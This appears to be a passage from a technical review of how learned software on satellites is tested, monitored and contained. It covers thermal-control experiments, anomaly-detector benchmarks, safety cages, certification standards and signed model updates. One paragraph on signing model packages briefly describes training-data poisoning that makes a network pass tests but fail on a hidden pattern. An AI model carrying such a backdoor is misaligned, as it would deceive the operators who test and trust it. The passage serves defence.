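Responding to telemetry is harder than flagging it, because the response must arrive while it is still correct. The clearest flight evidence comes from *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025), a temperature-control experiment that combined two learned programs on the 16-core processor of the space station's IMAGIN-e computer.

The first program, trained by reinforcement learning, changed the speed of 15 cores or switched them off. Its aim was to keep them as busy as possible without letting any sensor pass a temperature limit. The second, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters called Qwen2.5, ran on the remaining core. It read summaries of recent performance and adjusted one setting, *α*, which controlled how much the first program experimented with new actions. It could choose only from a few ranges and never controlled the cores directly.

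The language model took from 40 seconds to more than eight minutes to answer. On the ground, where temperatures changed slowly, Mousist let it review an hour of data at a time. In orbit, the station passes from sunlight to shadow and back every 90 minutes, and he tried reviews of 15 and 90 minutes. The table shows how often the processor passed its limit, on average:

| Test | Temperature controller alone | With the language model |
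|---|---|---|
| Ground, 24 hours | 88.7 | 51.3 |
| Orbit, 15-minute reviews | 66 | 82 |
| Orbit, 90-minute reviews | 66 | 22.3 |

Average processor use also fell from 40% to 23% with 15-minute reviews. With 90-minute reviews, it rose to 48%, so the controller was not avoiding heat simply by doing less work.

Mousist attributes the difference to delay, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. When a 15-minute review starts, its data are on average 7.5 minutes old. The model may take another eight minutes, and its advice then applies for 15 minutes. On average, the advice lags about 23 minutes behind the conditions it was based on, a quarter of an orbit. Advice based on data collected in sunlight could therefore take effect in shadow. A 90-minute review covers a whole orbit, and the next orbit is usually similar, so the eight-minute delay matters much less.

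Heat from the language model may have contributed too, since with 15-minute reviews the model could be running more than half the time. The increase from 66 to 82 could also easily be chance, because the standard deviations are 24 and 33 and the averages suggest about three runs of each kind. The fall to 22 is more convincing, but both comparisons use the same baseline runs, and the amount of sunlight the station receives changes over the weeks.

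ASTREA shows that a slow model can help to tune a fast controller when conditions repeat, but it did not diagnose a fault or recover from one. Faults usually do not repeat on schedule. A latch-up that started as the language model began an eight-minute answer could have destroyed the processor before the answer came. Urgent responses therefore need a fast program or a fixed rule, and a language model is better suited to tasks such as summarising the fault for the next contact.

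### Do simple limits work as well?

Many engineers would prefer well-chosen limits and simple statistics to a neural network, because they are easier to check and can run on almost any processor. The benchmarks give this preference some support.

One simple rule flags any reading more than five standard deviations from its channel's average. Another method, ECOD, looks at how rare each reading is among past values. If *p* is the share of past readings at least as extreme in one channel, ECOD adds up −log *p* over all the channels. Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, compared it with several neural networks. The scores below are F0.5, except for the F1 scores in the last row:

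| Data | Simpler method | Neural network | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA Mission 1, six channels | Five deviations: 0.253 | Telemanom: 0.786 | Kotowski and colleagues |
| ESA Mission 2, all channels | Five deviations: 0.241 | Telemanom: 0.071 | Kotowski and colleagues |
| ESA Mission 1, six channels | ECOD: 0.448 | Convolutional network: 0.408 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| ESA Mission 1, all channels | ECOD: 0.065 | Graph network: 0.781 | Nguyen and colleagues |
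| OPS-SAT | Logistic regression: 0.800 | Small network: 0.946 | Ruszczak and colleagues |

Simple rules do well when events are large, sudden jumps, as many in Mission 2 are. They do worse when an event shows up in the timing of a reading or its relation to other channels. The graph network, which learns how channels depend on each other, had its largest lead on the full set. The networks in the last three rows also learned from labelled events, which a new satellite does not have.

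The two rows from Nguyen and colleagues are weaker evidence than the others. The team left out the benchmark's penalty for flagging normal time, and some of ECOD's scores do not match its published precision and recall. The neural networks' accuracy figures also do not fit the team's formula for events, so the two groups may have been scored differently.

The rule's score depends heavily on the chosen limit. On all of Mission 2's channels, it scored 0.241 with a limit of five standard deviations and 0.018 with three. Learned systems also benefit from simple parts. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes a system that came third in a contest on Mission 1 and used logistic regression to combine the results from many channels. It scored 0.853 on the hidden data, but 0.564 when a more complex recurrent network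 replaced the logistic regression.

A new mission could reasonably start with limits and a simple statistical rule, and add a network only if it finds faults that these miss without raising too many false alarms. Operators could test this by recording the network's alarms for some months without letting them trigger any action.

### A detector on the computer it watches

A detector cannot report a fault that stops it from running. *Anomaly detection using deep learning respecting the resources on board a CubeSat* (Horne et al., 2023) describes a detector small enough to share a microcontroller with the satellite's control software. This saves hardware, but if the microcontroller hangs, the satellite loses both its control software and its detector. ASTREA had the same weakness because its language model ran on the processor it was helping to cool.

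A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. If a particle flips a bit in the stored threshold and makes it very large, the detector keeps running but never raises an alarm, just as it would on a healthy satellite. Running the detector on a recording of a known fault would expose this, just as a stored test image would expose a faulty accelerator.

Image-analysis models also need monitoring, because their answers can go wrong while every temperature and voltage is normal. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) describes a monitor that queries a vision-language model about each image in six wordings and treats growing disagreement among the answers as a sign of trouble. In a ground test with artificial stripes on the images, the monitor switched off the model's estimates of ice and snow, whose average error eventually rose from 2.7 to 20.3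 percentage points. It left the cloud estimates on, although their error grew from 12.8 to 15.0 points. The monitor depends on the model it is checking, so it would miss an error that the model repeats in all six answers.

Recent detectors are small enough to make a separate computer practical. A network that needs 59 KB of memory could run on its own microcontroller, connected directly to a few important sensors. If the microcontroller also served as the main computer's watchdog, it would still need a fixed rule for what to do when the computer's signal stops, because the fault could be in the computer, its power supply or the cable.

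## How learned flight software can be tested and contained

A fixed rule, such as "restart the computer if its signal stops for ten seconds", can go through the usual approval process for flight software. A neural network fits that process badly because most of the checks are meant for code written by programmers, and the network's weights are learned from data. Engineers can test the network on far more data than they would use for ordinary code, and surround it with ordinary software that limits what it can do.

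### What flight software normally has to show

Suppose a camera must switch off when the battery is low or the Sun is too close. Engineers trace this requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check the code, and other engineers review the code. The same inputs should always give the same result, so that anyone can repeat a failed test. In a failure modes and effects analysis, the team also lists how each part can fail and what each failure would do to the spacecraft.

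Engineers then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Life-critical aviation software must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The camera rule needs three tests: one with neither condition true, one with only the battery low and one with only the Sun too close.

A neural network's code consists mostly of the same multiplications and additions, repeated with different weights, so processing a single image can run nearly every line. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that the code coverage measure used in aviation doesn't fit neural networks, and that even perfect coverage is little evidence of how a network handles rare inputs. A team can instead count how many neurons become active during testing, but a neuron can be active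 even when the network's answer is wrong.

The requirement is also harder to write down. "Find wildfires" does not define whether a gas flare or a smouldering field counts, so that depends on how the training images are labelled. The dataset is therefore part of the requirement, and the team should review its labels and track its versions as with a written specification.

The data also have to cover the conditions of use. If six properties of a scene, such as season and terrain, can each take four values, there are 4,096 combinations but only 240 pairs of values from different properties. A dataset can include every pair and still lack most of the combinations. The missing combinations matter because, as Kuhn and colleagues note, accidents can involve several conditions at once.

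Repeatability is less of a problem. The Air Current explains that a frozen model, one that has stopped learning, can be deterministic on suitable hardware, although NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI's "probabilistic nature" with deterministic software. The uncertainty lies in how a frozen model will respond to untested inputs.

### What current guidance asks for

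European space projects use standards from ECSS, a joint effort of ESA, national agencies and industry. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) acknowledges that the existing software quality rules suit deterministic control programs, not learned ones. It advises teams to follow those rules anyway and leave out only the steps that a neural network makes impossible.

The handbook does not cover category A software, whose failure could cause catastrophic harm that nothing else is in place to prevent. Software whose failure could end the mission is in category B, but it moves down to category C if a separate category B program can prevent that loss. A network can therefore be held to less strict requirements if the software that protects against its failure meets the category B requirements.

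The rules are still changing. ECSS revised its general software standard in April 2025 (ECSS, 2025), and its list from that autumn has a separate machine learning standard as in production or planned (ECSS, 2025). ESA is also funding KP Labs and Airbus to develop test methods that could extend the handbook. They will try these on telemetry, vision-based navigation and Earth observation.

NASA (2022) issued software engineering requirements that remain in effect until March 2027. A separate standard has covered software assurance and safety since 2020. NASA (2026) describes an electronic handbook that brings the guidance together and lists what a project must have ready before each review. The handbook topic *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the project has a documented AI safety case, which is a structured argument, backed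 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Aviation is a useful comparison. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into systems that assist a person (Level 1), work with a person (Level 2) or act with more autonomy (Level 3). Its first guidance covered only Level 1. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* lists that guidance's main parts as analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the learning process, explainability and reduction of the remaining safety risk. The first certification efforts concern only frozen models, according to The Air Current.

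These levels do not fit satellites well. A pilot can ignore bad advice at once, but a satellite's operators may be hours from their next contact. Software that recommends where to point a camera would count as an assistant in a cockpit, but nobody could review its recommendation on CogniSAT-6, which had six seconds to analyse an image.

### Corrupted computations and wrong models

A network can give a wrong answer because radiation has corrupted the calculation, or because it learned the wrong thing. Triple redundancy protects against corrupted calculations but not against mistakes learned in training.

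Engineers at Mission Control, a Canadian company, moved part of the calculation in ESA's image-sorting network on the OPS-SAT satellite from the main processor to a reprogrammable chip. *Deploying Artificial Intelligence Capabilities by Hybridizing a Neural Network on a Satellite* (Chavier, Bonham-Carter and colleagues, 2023) compares this version with a conventional one on 100 new images taken in orbit. The two versions gave every image the same label, and both were 98% accurate, so they must have made the same two mistakes. Their agreement is good evidence that the new version calculates correctly, but comparing them could not reveal mistakes they shared.

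| | Corrupted computation | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | A flipped bit in memory | A gap or error in the training data |
| Same image on a healthy copy | Correct answer | Same wrong answer |
| Three copies | Usually outvote the error | Agree on the error |
| Restart with clean weights | Usually fixes it | Changes nothing |
| Remedy | Error correction, voting, reloading | Better data, retraining, a different method |

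Operators can distinguish a fault in the satellite's computation from a bad model or bad input if the satellite saves the input as well as the answer. They run the saved input through a copy of the model on the ground. If the copy gives a different answer, the satellite's computation is suspect. If it gives the same wrong answer, they should look at the model, or at the sensor and calibration that produced the input.

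NASA's advice for ordinary software, republished by SciTechDaily, also fits this distinction. NASA recommends doing more to detect wrong behaviour, not just crashes, and relying less on rebooting. A reboot that loads clean weights can clear a radiation error, but it restores a badly trained model unchanged.

A check that works differently from a model can catch the model's mistakes if the two fail on different inputs. Two networks trained on the same images may fail on the same inputs, which is a good reason for ECSS's advice: "Do not mitigate ML with more ML".

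### How much testing can establish

By the rule of three, a team needs 3,000 independent images, all classified correctly, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the network gets one wrong, the team needs about 4,700 in total. An image classifier can meet this standard if people have time to label the images.

Testing alone cannot show that the most serious failures are rare enough. ECSS quotes an aviation requirement that the probability of a catastrophic event stay below one in a billion per flight hour. To support that with tests, a team would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a fleet of 1,000 satellites.

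The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 30 passes, with 100 similar images from each. If the correlation between errors within a pass is only 0.1, the images count as roughly 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or 275 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

The tests must also resemble the conditions of use. If only 30 of the 3,000 images show snow, the software could classify all of them correctly and still have a failure rate of nearly 10% on snow. ECSS therefore recommends separate tests on the inputs that carry the most risk.

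Retraining or quantising a network produces a new model, so the count of successful trials starts again. Chavier and colleagues similarly went back to the first stage of testing whenever they changed their software during development. They tested it on a development board, then on ESA's ground replica of the satellite, then with the replica's camera, and finally in orbit.

Simulation can supply millions more trials, and some methods search for cases close to failure. Such searches are efficient, but they find only failures the simulator can produce. InnoCube's attitude controller trained for a billion simulated seconds, yet the real reaction wheels had faults that the simulator did not include.

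For some properties, engineers can replace trials with a mathematical proof, such as a proof that no input within a given range makes a controller command more than a certain torque. Such proofs are difficult even for simple networks, and according to ECSS they can take more computing power than the training did. Engineers must also be able to write the property as a formula. No formula defines which images show a fire, so nobody can prove that a detector will find every such image.

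### Keeping a camera away from the Sun

Runtime assurance lets a learned controller act only while a simpler, trusted monitor determines that the system is safe. Otherwise, a trusted backup takes over, so there is no need to prove that the learned controller is always right. ECSS calls this kind of arrangement a safety cage.

Suppose a camera must stay at least 30 degrees from the Sun, and a neural network turns the satellite from one target to the next:

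1. The network proposes a torque for the reaction wheels.
2. The monitor reads the camera's angle from the Sun and the satellite's rotation rate. It calculates how close the camera could get if the network made the worst possible move before the backup began to brake.
3. If the camera would stay outside the limit, a switch passes the network's command to the wheels. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup.
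4. The backup, a short conventional program, stops the rotation and turns the camera away from the Sun.
5. The network regains control only after the camera has stayed well outside the limit for a set time, or after operators approve. Without this delay, control could pass rapidly back and forth.

The monitor has to act early because the satellite cannot stop at once. If *r* is the rotation rate, *a* the fastest rate at which the wheels can speed up or slow down the rotation, and *t* the reaction time, the satellite may turn through an angle of

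*s* = *rt* + *at*²/2 + (*r* + *at*)² / (2*a*)

The first two terms cover the reaction time, when the network might still be accelerating the satellite's turn towards the Sun, and the last term covers the braking. Suppose the satellite turns at 2 degrees per second, the wheels can change that rate by 0.1 degrees per second every second, and the reaction time is one second. Then *s* is about 24 degrees. With 3 more degrees for measurement errors, the backup has to take over at 57 degrees from the Sun. If the satellite turns at only 0.5 degrees per second, the backup can take over at 35 degrees.

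The 30-degree forbidden zone covers 7% of the sky, but to stay safe at full speed, the network has to avoid 23% of the sky. A monitor that allowed fast turns away from the Sun would be less restrictive but harder to verify.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, and can use ordinary methods for all three. Their proof is reliable only if its assumptions hold. If wear halves the wheels' maximum torque, the satellite turns through 44 degrees and stops with the camera only 13 degrees from the Sun. An automatic shutter would still protect the camera.

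The backup can also create new dangers. For example, the shortest turn away from the Sun might sweep a star tracker's field of view across it. ECSS warns about such intermediate unsafe states. For category B uses, it also recommends that the network and the safety cage share as little hardware as possible, so that one fault cannot disable both.

A safety cage that never intervenes in flight, like InnoCube's, remains partly untested. Operators could test the whole sequence without risking the camera by giving the monitor a false Sun position in a harmless part of the sky and commanding a turn towards it. Stanford used virtual obstacles for Astrobee in a similar way.

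The same idea can protect against a bad measurement. In an ECSS example, a network estimates the distance to another spacecraft from images, and a Kalman filter calculates the range of plausible values. An estimate outside that range raises an alarm, and the spacecraft can fall back on its other sensors or move away. The filter also needs data from those other sensors, because if it relied only on the network, a slowly growing error could shift the plausible range with it and never raise the alarm.

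### Mistakes that break no safety limit

When the network misses a fire, the satellite stays within its safety limits. It points correctly, its temperatures are normal, and no alert goes out. A monitor could catch the mistake only by detecting the fire, which is the network's own task.

Running a simple reference program alongside a learned network can reduce missed detections. Suppose the network misses 10% of fires, a rule based on infrared brightness misses 30%, and the satellite sends an alert when either detects a fire. If their misses are independent, the satellite will miss only 3% of fires. But if thin cloud hides the same fires from both, it could miss up to 10%. It will also send the false alarms from both.

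Software can also check whether an input resembles the training data. Suppose the training images had an average brightness of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An image with an average of 0.60 is four standard deviations above the training average, so the network's answer should be trusted less. A check like this might have warned Φ-Sat-2's team that their marine detector was receiving a different kind of brightness value from the one used in training.

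This check cannot detect every unfamiliar scene, because a strange image may have an ordinary average. When an image does look unfamiliar, the satellite should keep it and give it priority for downlink, since a new eruption would also look unfamiliar. The satellite should withhold any action that depends on the network's answer.

The attribute reliability monitor, which Mousist presented in October 2026, checks a model's answers instead of its inputs. This is the monitor that compares a vision-language model's answers to six wordings of the same request. For each attribute, such as the share of the image covered by water, it expresses the disagreement as *z*, the number of standard deviations above the average for clean images, and updates a running total:

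new total = max(0, old total + *z* − 0.25)

In the test, the system stopped using an attribute when its total passed about 14.5. Mousist set this threshold using simulations of clean images, aiming for a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 675 images.

If disagreement stays one standard deviation above normal, the monitor's running total grows by 0.75 per image and passes the threshold on the twentieth image. A single image with disagreement five standard deviations above normal adds only 4.75. The monitor can therefore detect a lasting change, such as a deteriorating sensor, but it usually can't stop the first wrong answer.

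In a ground test with increasingly blurred images, the monitor led the system to switch off five of six attributes, although the error had risen for only four of them. Mousist therefore treats an alarm as a reason to reassess an answer, not as proof that it is wrong. The method is also slow. With a model that takes 22 seconds to answer, six answers would take more than two minutes per image.

### Installing a new model and going back

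When monitoring reveals a problem, operators may need to replace the model. The new one could be worse than the old one, or stop the computer from working. ECSS therefore recommends a secure upload and a gradual change. A cautious procedure would be:

1. Operators digitally sign a package that contains the weights, the matching calibration settings, a version number and the names of the satellites that should receive it.
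2. The satellite checks the signature and stores the package next to the old model.
3. It runs the new model on stored images and compares the answers with those from the ground.
4. The new model runs in "shadow mode", in which the satellite records its answers but acts on the old model's.
5. After operators approve, the new model handles a small share of cases and then gradually more.
6. If a monitor raises an alarm, or operators do not confirm the change by a deadline, the satellite returns to the old model and its settings.

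The signature matters because a hash, like those SpIRIT used to find damaged files, does not show who sent a file. An attacker who replaces a model can also calculate a new hash, but would need the operators' private key to forge a signature. A common type of signature takes only 64 bytes, which is little even for SpIRIT's slow uplink. The satellite should also reject old packages that someone sends again, while still accepting a signed command to return to its stored version.

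A signed model can still be faulty. An attacker who can alter the training data may teach a network to behave normally in tests but fail on a particular pattern, and the operators would sign it without knowing. They therefore need to control access to the training data as well as the signing key. For a promptable model like NAVI-Orbital's, they should also sign prompts, since a new prompt can change what the satellite does.

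Shadow mode works well for image classifiers, because the image does not depend on which model is in control. It is less informative for controllers: if the old controller turned right and the new one would have turned left, the recording can't show what would have happened after the left turn. A learned controller therefore also needs short trials in which it has control, with a backup ready.

Operators can also expand a model's authority in stages. After shadow mode, it could rank images for downlink, then send alerts, and only later point the camera. The evidence needed for each step should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If monitoring raises an alarm, the satellite should reduce the model's authority automatically, but only operators should restore it.

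### Who should have the final decision

Gradual approval takes people's time, and operators of large constellations have little time for each satellite. *AI is ready to run spacecraft* (Halliwell, 2026) argues that constellations are becoming harder for human operators to manage and asks whether the industry will let AI help. If each of the million satellites in SpaceX's Starmind plan needed one decision a day, operators would have to make nearly 12 decisions a second.

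This argument for automation is convincing, but it does not show that the automation has to be learned. CASPER, a conventional planner, ran Earth Observing-1 for more than twelve years. Learned software still has to outperform such a planner or handle something that engineers can't program.

Others want people to make the final decisions. Tremper (2026) argues in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI is not yet intelligent enough to deal with the unknown and keep human travellers safe. Camp (2026) favours, in *Space tech*, having AI do the heavy computation while human experts make the final decisions, because models struggle with unprecedented events.

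That arrangement works when people have time to check the answer and something to check it against. An analyst can compare a description of a flood with the image before anyone sends a boat. At 12 decisions a second, though, people couldn't check each one before approving it. They can instead set the limits in advance, review samples and handle the cases that the software refers to them.

*StarMind* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how often large models' outputs pass verification and how well the models' stated uncertainty matches their accuracy. These are sensible measures for a model that supports decisions. For instance, a conventional program could check a language model's proposed schedule against the battery and pointing limits and reject it if it was unsafe, but this check would not show whether the model had chosen the most useful targets.

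### Cheap satellites and shared mistakes

Builders of cheap satellites often accept more risk. They can argue that a failed experiment costs little and teaches them something, and that years of verification could cost more than a replacement. This tolerance for risk benefited Chavier and colleagues, who could try their software on OPS-SAT because ESA had built and flown it for experiments.

The argument is sound as long as the builder bears the loss, but debris from a collision also endangers other satellites. A 5 kg CubeSat that hits something at 10 km/s releases about 250 megajoules, equivalent to about 60 kg of TNT. ECSS rates major damage to public or private property as critical, so a failure that causes such damage is critical even if the CubeSat was cheap.

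The risk depends on what the software controls. An image classifier on a CubeSat without thrusters can hardly change the satellite's chance of a collision. When a satellite has thrusters, a wrong command could put it on a collision course, and a computer failure could prevent it from avoiding a collision. Gong and colleagues point out that larger fleets also make collision avoidance and disposal more demanding. A cheap satellite with thrusters therefore needs a trusted monitor as much as an expensive one does.

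A fleet that shares one model can also fail all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 satellites has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one satellite fails per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If instead a flaw in the shared model causes the failures, all 1,000 might work on most days but fail together on one day in 1,000. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case the operators have no working satellites left to take over.

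Such a flaw could stay hidden until conditions change. A model trained mostly on summer images might start failing across the fleet at the first heavy snow. Spare satellites would not help if they ran the same model.

Operators can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few satellites first. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 satellite-days, they need about 3,000 satellite-days of testing, or 30 days on 100 satellites. But a month-long test in summer cannot reveal a problem with snow, however many satellites take part. Keeping an older, well-tested model on part of the fleet gives some protection against such problems, if that model does not have the same flaw.

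Operators should also update the learned software and its safety monitor separately. If one package replaced both on every satellite, a single mistake could introduce a fault and remove the protection against it.
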